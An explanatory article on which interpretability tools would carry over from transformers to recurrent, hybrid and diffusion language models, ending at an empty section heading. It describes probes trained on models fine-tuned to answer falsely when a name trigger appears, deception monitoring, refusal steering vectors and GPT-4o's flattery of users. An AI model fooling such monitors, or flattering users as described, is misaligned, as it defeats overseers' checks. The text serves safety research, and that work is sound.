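# Which interpretability tools would survive a move beyond transformers

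## From transformers to recurrent, hybrid and diffusion language models

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network turns its input into its output. Researchers record a model's activations, the numbers it computes along the way, and try to find out what information they carry and how the model uses it. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, because examining a model's internals might reveal failures, such as deception, that behavioural tests miss.

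Researchers developed most current interpretability tools on transformers, which have dominated language modelling for years. Laboratories now release models with other architectures, and nobody knows for certain which tools will work on them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists transfer beyond transformers as an open problem.

Four tools matter most for this question. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to read one property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

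A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is active and try to name what it represents.

A transcoder is also sparse, but it learns to reproduce a layer component's output from its input. Researchers can replace the component with the transcoder and follow the computation feature by feature.

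An attribution graph shows how strongly the active features influence one another and the model's output on a single prompt. Researchers compute it on a replacement model, a copy of the original in which transcoders replace some components.

Some of these tools predate transformers. As Barez and colleagues recount, in 1991 Elman followed the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence, and in 2015 and 2016 Karpathy, Li and their colleagues found single neurons in recurrent networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line lengths. The studies that made probes popular began in 2015, two years before the transformer. SAEs reached models with billions of parameters only around mid-2024, when nearly all language models were transformers.

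### Inside a transformer block

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of fixed width. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Each layer computes an output from a normalised copy of the stream and adds it to the stream. Because layers add to the stream instead of overwriting it, what an early layer wrote stays available to later layers unless something cancels it.

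A transformer block makes two such additions. Write x_t for the residual stream at position t, and leave out the normalisation:

x_t ← x_t + Attention(x_1, …, x_t)

x_t ← x_t + MLP(x_t)

Attention moves information between positions. Learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query q_t, a key k_t and a value v_t. The model compares the current query with every key so far, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

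a_{t,i} = softmax_i(q_t · k_i / √d_k), output_t = Σ_{i≤t} a_{t,i} v_i

where d_k is the length of a key. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. A large weight on the earlier "Potter" lets the model copy it. Each layer runs several of these comparisons, or heads, in parallel.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each position separately. It projects the position's vector up to a wider layer of hidden units, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. Attention is therefore the block's token mixer, which moves information between positions, while the MLP is the channel mixer, which combines the entries within one vector. Many large models use a mixture of experts, which splits the MLP into experts and runs only a few of them on each token.

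While a transformer generates text, it stores the key and value of every earlier token in the KV cache. The memory this takes grows with the length of the text, and the total work of comparing tokens with one another grows with the square of the length. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) argues that attention is both effective and inefficient because it does not compress its context at all.

### Mamba

Mamba does compress. Where a transformer has its cache, a Mamba layer has a recurrent state, a fixed-size memory that the layer updates at each token and reads later. The design belongs to the family of state-space models, and at its core is a pair of equations that apply to each channel separately:

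h_t = Ā_t h_{t−1} + B̄_t u_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Here u_t is the channel's input at token t, a single number, and h_t is the channel's state, a short vector. Ā_t sets how much of the old state is kept, B̄_t sets how the new input enters, and C_t turns the state into the output y_t. Earlier state-space models used the same three quantities at every token, so they could not keep one word and drop the next. Gu and Dao made these quantities depend on the current token. With a single number as each channel's state and the simplest settings, the update becomes h_t = (1 − g_t)h_{t−1} + g_t u_t. The channel ignores a filler like "um" when the gate g_t is near 0, and replaces its old state with the current input when g_t is near 1.

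The layout of the whole block matters as much here as the recurrence. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, write it out in terms of the residual stream. One branch projects the stream into a wider space, mixes each token with its last few neighbours through a short convolution, and runs the state-space recurrence. A second branch computes a gate from the current token alone. The block multiplies the two branches entry by entry, projects the product back down and adds it to the stream:

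r_t ← r_t + W_o(s_t ∘ g_t)

with r_t for the residual stream, s_t for the output of the recurrent branch, g_t now for this second gate, ∘ for entrywise multiplication and W_o for the final projection.

That is the block's only addition. No separate MLP follows it, because Gu and Dao combined token mixing and channel mixing in one unit. Two Mamba blocks have roughly as many parameters as one transformer block, so the 130-million-parameter Mamba that Wang, Ge and colleagues studied has 24 layers, while Pythia-160M, the transformer they compared it with, has 12. They also remark that MLP neurons have hardly any counterpart in Mamba. Mamba does keep the residual stream, which has a width of 768 in both models.

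Mamba attracted attention because it performed well and was computationally efficient. In Gu and Dao's tests, its 2.8-billion-parameter version averaged 63.3% on a set of standard tasks, compared with 59.1% for the Pythia transformer of the same size and 61.7% for a Pythia model more than twice as large.

### Gated DeltaNet

The recurrent layer that has since been adopted most widely in large open models came from a different line of work, linear attention. Linear attention drops the softmax from ordinary attention, so the output at token t is Σ (k_i · q_t) v_i. Factoring the query out of the sum gives S_tᵀq_t, where S_t is the matrix Σ k_i v_iᵀ. The model can therefore add k_t v_tᵀ to the matrix at each token and then discard the token. The matrix works as an associative memory, which stores values under keys and returns a value when a query is similar to its key.

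Plain linear attention only ever adds. With keys of length d_k, the memory has room for at most d_k keys that do not interfere, and on a long text the associations begin to blur into each other. Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, lets the whole memory fade a little at each step. DeltaNet, another linear-attention design, overwrites the entry under the current key. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined the two:

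S_t = α_t(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ)S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

- S_t is the recurrent state after token t, a matrix of d_k rows and d_v columns (d_v is the length of a value). Each head has its own.
- k_t and v_t are the key and the value of the current token. The layer scales k_t to length one.
- α_t, between 0 and 1, is the decay. It shrinks everything in the memory by the same factor.
- β_t, also between 0 and 1, is the write strength.
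- I is the identity matrix, and ᵀ marks a transpose.

The layer computes both α_t and β_t from the current token. (Yang and colleagues write the same rule with the state transposed.)

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) breaks the formula into four steps that are easier to follow. First, the layer decays the old state: S̃ = α_t S_{t−1}. Then it reads the decayed state with the current key and subtracts the result from the target value v_t, which leaves an error e_t = v_t − S̃ᵀk_t. It writes only that error to the state: S_t = S̃ + β_t k_t e_tᵀ. Last, it reads the new state with the query to get the output, y_t = S_tᵀq_t. Substituting the first two steps into the third and expanding gives the single-line formula.

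The subtraction lets a new value fully or partly replace an old one stored under the same key. Suppose the memory holds one value, v, under some key, and the same key comes again with a new value, w. Without decay (α = 1), plain linear attention then returns v + w for that key. The delta rule returns w when β = 1 and the average of v and w when β = ½.

Gated DeltaNet adds similar components to Mamba's around the recurrence, with a short convolution on the queries, keys and values, and a gate on the output. But Yang and colleagues kept the overall layout of Llama, Meta's family of open transformers, and replaced only the self-attention with the new mixer. As in a transformer, a Gated DeltaNet layer therefore adds its output to the residual stream, and an MLP then adds its own.

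These recurrent models have no explicit table of attention weights, but a researcher can calculate similar coefficients. If one unrolls the simpler Mamba-2 rule, each earlier value v_i contributes to the output at token t with the coefficient (γ_t/γ_i)(k_i · q_t), where γ_t is the product of all the decays up to t. The model never forms these coefficients when it generates text token by token.

The update rule is still changing. Kimi Delta Attention gives each key channel its own decay, and *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) then splits β_t into separate gates for erasing and writing. A tool built around the exact form of one recurrence may need rebuilding for the next.

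### Why most new designs are hybrids

A fixed-size memory loses detail, which makes it harder for a model to find an exact item in its context. Yang and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on the same data and tested them on six retrieval tasks. The transformer averaged 37.0 and pure Gated DeltaNet averaged 30.6. A hybrid that combined Gated DeltaNet layers with attention over a sliding window of recent tokens averaged 39.0.

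For this reason, some language models are hybrids that combine recurrent layers with attention layers. The Qwen Team compared three versions of a mixture-of-experts model with 25 billion parameters. The version with full attention in every layer averaged 49.87 over nine benchmarks. Using Gated DeltaNet in three layers out of four raised the average to 53.81, while using sliding-window attention in those same layers gave 51.15. The team notes that such results do not isolate which component causes each improvement, and the results also come from the company that ships the design.

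Qwen3.5, Alibaba's 2026 generation of open models, shows the resulting pattern. According to *TinyCeNN-LM* (2026), the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, has 24 layers, with full attention at layers 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 23 (counting from zero) and Gated DeltaNet-style layers everywhere else. *TokenGate* (2026) notes that in the 2B model, the state of these recurrent layers summarizes all the tokens so far in one matrix, so an engineer cannot delete a single token from it the way one can delete an entry from a KV cache.

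Qwen3.5 depends on both its linear layers and its attention layers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that removing the linear layers multiplies perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by more than 35,000, while removing the attention layers multiplies it by about 82. Some of that gap may simply be because the model has three linear layers for each attention layer. Still, a researcher who studied only the attention layers of such a model would miss most of what it relies on to predict text.

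### Diffusion: a different way of writing

All the models so far write from left to right, one token after another. A masked diffusion language model fills in masked tokens over several passes instead. In training, one takes a text, draws a mask rate r at random between 0 and 1, hides that share of the tokens behind a mask symbol, and asks the model to recover them. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, give the loss as

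L = E[(1/r) Σ_{i masked} −log p(x_i | x^{(r)})]

where x^{(r)} is the partly masked text, x_i is the true token at position i, and E is the average over texts, mask rates and choices of what to mask. Only masked positions count, and the factor 1/r makes up for there being few of them when r is small.

To generate text, the model starts with a row of masks after the prompt. It predicts every masked token at once, keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again, repeating with fewer masks until none are left. The positions can be filled in any order. Some schemes choose them at random, while others start where the model is most confident, measured by the gap between its top two candidates or by how concentrated its whole prediction is. A word near the end of a sentence can therefore be filled in before one at the start. The model also recomputes the activations at each position on every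 pass, with different neighbours filled in each time.

Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, the two open diffusion models that Wang, Jiang and colleagues chose as representative, are transformers with attention, MLPs and a residual stream. The main structural difference from an ordinary left-to-right transformer is that a position may attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. The team was able to insert SAEs at the same numbered layers of the residual stream in Dream-7B and in Qwen-2.5-7B, which is a left-to-right model.

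"Beyond transformers" thus covers two separate changes. Mamba and Gated DeltaNet replace attention with a different token mixer but still generate text from left to right. Dream and LLaDA keep attention and generate text by diffusion instead. A tool might survive one change and fail under the other, and a laboratory could in principle make both at once.

| Design | Token mixer | Memory of earlier tokens | Separate MLP | How it writes |
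|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Attention | Key and value of each token | Yes | Left to right |
| Mamba | State-space recurrence | Fixed-size state | No | Left to right |
| Gated DeltaNet | Gated delta rule | Fixed-size matrix per head | Yes | Left to right |
| Qwen3.5 hybrid | Gated delta rule in three layers of four, attention in the fourth | Both kinds | Yes | Left to right |
| Dream, LLaDA | Attention in both directions | The whole text, on every pass | Yes | By filling in masks |

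All five have a residual stream.

### How far the move has gone by late 2026

Open hybrid models are no longer just laboratory experiments. According to Qwen's release log, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, the first Qwen model with hybrid attention, came out on 11 September 2025, and the first Qwen3.5 model followed on 16 February 2026. The Qwen3.5 model has 397 billion parameters, with 17 billion active at a time. Smaller Qwen3.5 models share its hybrid design, down to the 0.8B model released on 2 March. *SparseEngine* (Hao, Gu et al., 2026) describes Qwen3.6-27B as a hybrid of linear and ordinary attention, and LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) confirms that Qwen has used this combination from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8. The small models are especially useful for interpretability because a university group can train tools on them with modest hardware.

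Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which LMSYS presents as an early preview of Qwen4, goes further in two ways. Late in pretraining, the Qwen Team replaced the remaining full-attention layers with sparse attention, where each token attends to only about 2,000 selected earlier tokens. They also widened the residual stream to four parallel branches. Every attention, recurrent or MLP sublayer reads a gated average of the four branches and adds its output to each, scaled by a separate number per branch. The model still has a residual stream, but it is no longer one vector per position, even though the stream had seemed the part of the transformer least likely to change.

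Other groups have built hybrids too. Griffin and Samba, both from 2024, mix recurrent layers with sliding-window attention, MiniMax-01 interleaves linear and full attention, and Falcon-H1 runs attention and state-space heads in parallel within a layer. *What Broke & Why* reports that three teams independently arrived at Qwen's ratio of three linear layers to one full-attention layer. It says that an even split wastes memory and that using seven linear layers for each full-attention layer reduces recall.

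MiniMax, whose flagship had been a hybrid model, returned to full attention with M2 in October 2025. A single reversal doesn't establish a trend, but it is a reason not to treat the replacement of transformers as settled.

Diffusion language models are less widely adopted. In 2025, Inception Labs released Mercury, a commercial diffusion model initially aimed at writing code, and Google showed an experimental model called Gemini Diffusion. Outside researchers cannot inspect the internals of either model, so interpretability research relies mainly on Dream and LLaDA.

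OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little or nothing about the layers of their flagship models, so the share of recurrent layers in the most capable systems could be zero or large. The available evidence about adoption therefore covers only open models, and at present it relies heavily on models from one company.

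## Predicting a tool's survival from what it needs access to

Nobody knows which architecture language models will use in five years, but we can list what each interpretability tool needs from a model and check whether a new design still provides it. In general, the fewer architecture-specific features a tool needs, the more designs it will work on.

A tool's access requirement is the list of what it must be able to read, compute or change inside a model, and what structure it assumes there. It does not include legal permission or API access. The term is not standard, and no published source seems to state the rule in this general form.

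In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued for explaining models without looking inside them, partly because this makes it trivial to switch to a new model. Their method, LIME, makes small changes to one input, records how the prediction changes and fits a simple model to the results. They used it on several kinds of model, including random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and a recurrent network. LIME should survive almost any change of architecture.

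LIME also shows that needing little access can limit what a tool explains, so a low access requirement is useful only if the tool still reads enough to answer the question. When Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain why the recurrent network rated "This is not bad" as positive, it gave positive weight to both "not" and "bad". A researcher can see from those weights which words mattered, but not where the network combined them.

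### What goes into the requirement

A prediction can start with the tensor, or array of numbers, that the tool reads. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) presents OmniLens, which translates activations into predictions about the next token. OmniLens accepts any activation as wide as the residual stream, whether from the stream itself, from attention or from an MLP. By that description, it could also read the output of a Gated DeltaNet layer, which has the same width. It could not directly read the layer's recurrent state, because that state is a matrix of a different shape.

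A tool also needs to perform certain operations on the model. Recording activations takes only a forward pass, which is one run of the model on a text. Some tools need gradients, which measure how a small change in one number would affect the output. Others need interventions, where the researcher changes an activation and lets the model continue. Recurrent, hybrid and diffusion models allow all of these, but an intervention can become harder to interpret. For example, Barez and colleagues note that in mixture-of-experts models, patching an activation in one layer may change which experts the later layers select, making it hard to separate the effect of the activation from the effect of the rerouting.

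Some tools also depend on the model having a particular structure. A transcoder for an MLP requires an MLP, or at least a component whose output at each position depends only on its input at that position. Mamba has no separate MLP, so the transcoder has no obvious component to replace.

Most tools also assume some statistical property of the activations. A linear probe works if the concept of interest lies along a direction, and an SAE works if a few features add up to roughly the whole activation. An architecture diagram doesn't show whether a trained model meets these assumptions, so checking them always requires an experiment.

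| Tool | What it reads | Operations | Structure it assumes | Statistical assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | One vector per position | Forward pass | A vector of fixed width | The property lies along a direction |
| SAE | One vector per position | Forward pass, plus interventions to test features | A vector of fixed width | Few features are active at once |
| Transcoder | Input and output of one component | Forward pass, plus interventions to insert it | A component that works on each position separately | A few features reproduce the component's output |
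| Attribution graph | Every component between input and output | Forward pass and gradients, plus interventions to check it | Components that transcoders can replace, and token mixers that become linear after freezing | A few features carry most of the effect |

A new architecture can make a tool unusable by failing to meet just one of its requirements, so counting requirements is only a rough guide to which tools will survive. Comparing two tools' chances of survival is most reliable when one tool contains the other. For example, an attribution graph built from transcoders cannot work on a model where transcoders do not work.

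### The tuned lens as a worked case

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, reasoned about one tool in just this way. The tuned lens shows what a model would predict if it stopped partway through its layers. Write h_ℓ for the residual stream at layer ℓ, and F_ℓ for whatever that layer computes. Each layer makes the update

h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

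and the scores that the model finally gives to the possible next tokens are

LayerNorm[h_ℓ + Σ_{j≥ℓ} F_j(h_j)] W_U

where LayerNorm rescales the vector and the matrix W_U turns it into one score per token. An older method, the logit lens, drops the sum and decodes h_ℓ as it stands. The tuned lens first applies a learned correction, A_ℓh_ℓ + b_ℓ. Researchers train one such correction per layer so that the early prediction comes as close as possible to the final one.

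In these formulas, F_ℓ is just whatever the layer adds, so it could be attention, an MLP or a recurrence. Paulo and colleagues therefore argued that the tuned lens depends conceptually on only one architectural feature, the pre-norm residual block, in which normalisation comes before the layer's computation. Mamba and RWKV (another recurrent language model) share this feature with modern transformers.

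The original transformer of 2017 normalised after the addition instead:

h_{ℓ+1} = LayerNorm(h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ))

Every layer then rescales everything earlier layers added, so the final vector is no longer a plain sum. Paulo and colleagues consider it unclear whether one can view such a model as refining a prediction step by step. Mamba is closer to a modern transformer in this respect than the first transformer was.

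They also note that the tuned lens drew partly on 2016 work by Alain and Bengio, who used linear probes to extract early predictions from the middle layers of ResNets, a family of image classifiers with residual connections. Because the idea had already carried over from image networks to transformers, it seemed likely to carry over again, and the lenses that Paulo and colleagues trained on Mamba and RWKV did work. The precedent alone would have been weak evidence, since a probe on an image classifier is not quite the same tool as a tuned lens.

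The same reasoning helps identify which architectural changes to worry about. Replacing attention with a recurrence leaves the formulas above intact, but splitting the residual stream into four parallel branches, as the Qwen Team did in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, does not. A researcher would first have to decide whether to apply the lens to one branch, all four or an average of them, and would have to make the same decision for probes and SAEs on the residual stream.

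### The recipe may survive when the artifact does not

The recipe for a tool is the procedure for building it, while the artifact is the probe or dictionary trained on one model. Researchers normally have to make a new artifact for every new model, even one with the same architecture, because two training runs do not put the same information in the same place.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) studies attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, across nine training runs of each of four sizes of the Pythia transformer. These heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, but their positions in the network varied considerably more than their timing. A procedure for finding the heads would therefore carry over to another run, but a list of the heads from one run would be partly wrong for the next. Trott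 also argues that the field lacks clear principles for when a finding about one model holds for another. That question remains open even when the tool that produced the finding runs on both models.

Researchers can sometimes convert an artifact instead of rebuilding it. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) ran the same unlabelled prompts through two models and fitted a linear map from one model's residual stream to the other's. They then used the map to convert tools, including a refusal direction, which makes a model refuse requests when added to its residual stream. With a map fitted on ordinary questions, the converted direction had 54% of the effect of the target model's own direction, averaged over 100 pairs of models. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the map's training data raised this to 102%.

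The map works only for the kind of text it was fitted on. It was fitted on ordinary questions without answers, including 600 from ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. But the direction that scores answers for correctness reads a question followed by a possible answer, and the map recovered only 16% of that direction's benefit on ARC. Adding unlabelled answers to the training data raised this to 88%. Armstrong and colleagues prove that if two models correspond linearly on the data, the error comes only from the part of the tool's direction that the data don't cover. They use this result to define a coverage score between 0 and 1. Refusal directions with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, while those below 0.8 recovered 4%.

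How much work conversion saves depends on the tool. Converting a refusal direction saves almost nothing, because one built from scratch in the target model with the same 32 prompts reached 97%. Converting the ARC direction saved about as much work as labelling 25 questions.

Armstrong and colleagues studied only transformers and did not convert SAE features or circuits. Their procedure needs only one vector per prompt from each model, so it should also run between a transformer and Mamba. Whether a linear map would fit well between them is a statistical question that only an experiment can answer.

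### Three grades of survival

A tool can survive at three levels. At the lowest, it runs and produces a probe, a dictionary or a graph. At the middle level, its output faithfully describes what the model computes. At the highest, it serves a safety purpose, such as catching deception.

A tool can easily reach the lowest grade without reaching the middle one, because an SAE or a transcoder will fit almost any activations to some degree. Barez and colleagues point out that two networks can produce the same output by different internal algorithms. A replacement model may therefore have extra circuits or be missing some of the original's, so finding no deception circuit in it does not show that the original has none.

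The highest grade is in doubt even for transformers. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, is optimistic about the long run but writes that interpretability has not come close to making AI safer so far. His example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which began to flatter its users to an extreme degree. People noticed this from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody analysed circuits or activations. The essay is from August 2025, but Barez and colleagues still describe the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer as largely untested. They do mention one encouraging case from 2024, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues used a model's activations to detect a deceptive behaviour that standard behavioural tests miss.

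A fair test of a tool on a new architecture therefore compares its results there with its results on a transformer. If an attribution graph is only partly faithful on Mamba, this is a failure to transfer only to the extent that attribution graphs are more faithful on a transformer of similar size.

### Predictions for the four tools

The table below uses the access requirements to predict how three design changes would affect each tool. "Unchanged" means a researcher follows the same procedure and only trains a new artifact. "Adapted" means part of the procedure needs new mathematics. "Redesigned" means the new design lacks the component the tool was built for. The entries cover only whether the tool runs, which is the lowest grade.

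| Tool | Recurrent | Hybrid | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Unchanged on the residual stream | Unchanged on the residual stream | Unchanged within one pass |
| SAE | Unchanged on the residual stream, adapted for the recurrent state | Same as for recurrent models | Unchanged within one pass |
| Transcoder | Unchanged for the MLPs of Gated DeltaNet models, redesigned for Mamba | Unchanged for MLPs | Unchanged for MLPs |
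| Attribution graph | Adapted for Gated DeltaNet, redesigned for Mamba | Adapted, with separate rules for attention and recurrent layers | Adapted, with one graph per pass |

The entries for attribution graphs depend on freezing. Researchers hold input-dependent quantities at the values they took on one prompt, so that the rest of the computation is linear. In a transformer, they freeze the attention weights. In Gated DeltaNet, they could freeze the keys, queries, decay, write strength and output gate, and the layer's output would then be linear in the values it stored. A graph is therefore possible in principle, but each new update rule needs its own derivation. The graph also doesn't explain the frozen quantities, and a recurrent layer has more of them than an attention layer.

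Diffusion models such as Dream and LLaDA are still transformers within a single pass, but none of the four tools covers the choice of which tokens to keep after each pass. Barez and colleagues add that many studies treat the predicted next token, such as "yes" or "no", as the sign of what a model is doing. A diffusion model fills in several positions at once, so a researcher has to choose what to explain before drawing a graph.

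Access requirements give only a rough ranking of tools by how faithful they will remain when the architecture changes. A probe makes one approximation, while a replacement model makes one for every component it replaces, and the errors can build up from layer to layer. Attribution graphs, which are built from replacement models, will therefore probably lose more faithfulness than probes. Access requirements predict very little about which tools will reach the highest grade.

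Clear evidence against the rule would include a linear probe that regularly failed on Mamba's residual stream but succeeded on a comparable transformer, or an attribution-graph method that ran on a hybrid model without special treatment of the recurrent layers.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule is arguably close to a truism, since a tool that needs less will run on more models. It is informative only if researchers write down a tool's requirements before testing it. Otherwise, anyone can explain away a failure by adding a requirement afterwards.

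A more serious problem is that the rule predicts only whether a tool applies, and a tool may apply even when the important computation has moved to a tensor it does not read. For example, an SAE on the residual stream will run on Mamba even if the information that matters is in the recurrent state, and the researcher could not tell from the SAE's output that anything was missing.

Even small changes to attention can affect what a tool finds in ways that its access requirements don't predict. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) intervened on single attention heads. Intervening on the most influential head flipped the output in 43–63% of cases in models with standard multi-head attention, but in only 20% of cases in models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share the same keys and values. The intervention needs the same access in both kinds of model.

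The published evidence also makes the rule look somewhat stronger than it is, because researchers tend to start with the tools that are easiest to move. Paulo and colleagues tested steering vectors, the tuned lens and probes, and left circuit-based tools to future work. They also excluded StripedHyena, an early hybrid, because its attention layers put it outside their definition of a recurrent network. Their results are good evidence that tools with few access requirements transfer, but they don't show whether more demanding tools fail.

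### Other ways to predict survival

The main alternative is to predict a tool's survival from how similar the models are. If Mamba and a transformer learn the same features, the same tools may work on both. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) reports a close match between SAE features in Mamba and Pythia, a transformer, and infers that circuit analysis, causal tracing and feature steering are likely to transfer. But the paper acknowledges that the match may be inflated, because the Pythia dictionary had 32,768 features and the Mamba one had 12,288, which gave each Mamba feature many candidates to match.

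The inference also needs more support for circuit analysis, because two models can share a feature and compute it differently. Usama and Chang found that some shared features have no causal effect and some causal features are not shared. The similarity between their models' activations, where 1 means the same geometry, fell from 0.875 before the models settled on an answer to 0.274 afterward. Similarity is more useful as evidence about the statistical part of the access requirement, and it may also show whether researchers can reuse feature names from an older model.

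For the next year or so, available software is a better guide to a tool's survival than its access requirements. Dumas (2025) explains that TransformerLens, a widely used library, needs manual adaptation for each architecture. His own library, *nnterp*, gives more than 50 model variants from 16 families a common interface, mostly by renaming their parts automatically. It includes the logit lens and activation steering, but provides attention probabilities only for models that support them. So what the software offers already depends partly on access requirements, and a missing library can take just a few weeks to write.

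Research effort also affects survival. Researchers may adapt even a tool that needs a lot of access if they put in enough work, and popular tools attract more of that work. Barez and colleagues list steering vectors, tuned lenses, knowledge editing and evaluations of circuit analysis among the methods that researchers have adapted, with varying success, to models other than language transformers. Attribution graphs are a good test of whether effort or access better predicts survival, because they have attracted a lot of interest and need extensive access to the model. If researchers adapt them to hybrid models as quickly as residual-stream SAEs, and they work as well there, effort is the better predictor.

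## Linear probes, lenses and steering vectors

Probes, lenses and steering vectors require less of a model than any other tool that reads its activations. If they had failed on Mamba, there would be little point in trying more demanding tools.

### What each tool computes

Take a vector h, usually the residual stream at one layer and one token position. A logistic probe turns it into a probability:

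p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^{−x})

A researcher collects activations from labelled examples, such as true and false answers, and fits the direction w and the offset b so that p is near 1 for one label and near 0 for the other. The researcher can score a whole text by averaging w · h over all its positions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a 2026 comparison of classifiers for Google's models, uses this average as its linear baseline. An attention probe instead learns which positions to give the most weight.

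Neither the logit lens nor the tuned lens needs labels, because both decode the vector with the model's own unembedding matrix W_U. In the notation of the previous section:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm[h_ℓ] W_U

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

A steering vector is a difference between two averages. One average covers examples that show some behaviour z, such as refusing a request, and the other covers examples that don't:

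v_ℓ = E[h_ℓ | z] − E[h_ℓ | not z]

h_ℓ ← h_ℓ + m v_ℓ

The multiplier m sets how strongly the researcher pushes the model, and a negative m pushes it away from the behaviour.

A probe needs labels, a lens needs the unembedding matrix, and steering needs the ability to add to the vector. None of the formulas contains an attention weight, a key or a gate. But all three methods assume that the information lies along directions in the vector, and that assumption still had to be tested on Mamba. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) points out that the success of linear tools does not by itself explain why a deep nonlinear network should be readable this way.

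Newer tools translate the same activation vector into text. Barez and colleagues cover Patchscopes, which uses the language model itself to explain an activation, and LatentQA, which fine-tunes a language model to put activations into words. Natural language autoencoders turn an activation into a description and then try to rebuild the activation from it. All of these should run wherever probes run, but there seem to be no published tests of whether their descriptions would be as accurate on a recurrent model.

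### Probes on models that answer falsely

A 2024 study by Paulo and colleagues seems to be the first systematic test of linear tools on modern recurrent language models. To test probes, they fine-tuned a separate copy of Mamba 2.8b on each of eleven tasks with two possible answers. Each fine-tuned model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes systematic errors when it contains "Bob". As a control, they did the same with BTLM-3b, a transformer of similar size pretrained on the same dataset.

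The probes were trained on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested on hard questions with "Bob". A probe passes this test if it finds the correct answer when the model gives a false one, without having seen labels for any such case. Someone monitoring a deceptive model would face a similar problem, because nobody could label the questions that matter most.

The scores below are AUROC values. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Paulo and colleagues describe seven probing methods and report scores for six:

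| Probing method | Mamba 2.8b | BTLM-3b |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Contrastive representation clustering | 0.71 | 0.68 |

(For logistic regression on contrast pairs, the paper's summary gives BTLM 0.52, but its scores for the eleven tasks average 0.71.)

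The table shows that moving from a transformer to Mamba did not make the probes noticeably worse. Mamba scores higher in every row, but this is weak evidence that it is easier to probe. Nearly half of its lead under logistic regression comes from multiplication alone, where the probe scored 0.83 on Mamba and 0.48 on BTLM.

The probes also failed on the same tasks in Mamba and in BTLM, a transformer. Every method scored close to 0.5 on modular arithmetic and squaring in both models. For modular arithmetic, the reason may be that the models couldn't solve the problems, since even their honest "Alice" answers to hard questions scored only 0.59. That doesn't explain the failure on squaring, where the honest answers scored 0.77 on Mamba and 0.76 on BTLM.

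Paulo and colleagues also built an anomaly detector from the same probes. They joined the probe outputs from all layers into one vector per example, fitted a Gaussian distribution to the easy "Alice" examples, and measured how far each new example lay from it. They tested whether the detector could tell hard "Bob" examples from hard "Alice" ones. Depending on the probing method, it scored 0.76 to 0.82 on Mamba and 0.81 to 0.85 on BTLM, so the transformer did slightly better here.

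### Lenses and tied embeddings

Paulo and colleagues tested the lenses on three sizes of Mamba, from 790 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and on the 3-billion-parameter RWKV-v4. As on transformers, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth.

Mamba differed in its early layers, where the lenses mostly returned the token the model had just read and the logit lens had much higher perplexity than on RWKV. This happened because these Mamba models have tied embeddings, meaning they use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens. An early vector is still close to the embedding of the current token, so decoding it gives that token back. Paulo and colleagues suspect that tied embeddings also explain why Mamba's tuned lenses had somewhat higher perplexity than those of RWKV and Pythia at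 the same relative depth.

Tied embeddings are unrelated to recurrence, since GPT-2, a transformer, also has them. A researcher who compared a tied Mamba with an untied transformer could easily mistake the effect of tying for an effect of the architecture.

Later results support the view that the tuned lens survives. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) gave models prompts that require an unstated intermediate concept and measured how highly a lens ranked that concept. The tuned lens scored higher on Mamba-2 than on a Pythia transformer of about the same size in five of six task groups. Mamba-2 also answered slightly more two-step questions correctly (25 of 90, compared with 19 for Pythia), so its higher scores are weak evidence that the lens works better on Mamba-2, but there is no sign that the lens fails there.

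### Steering through the stream and through the state

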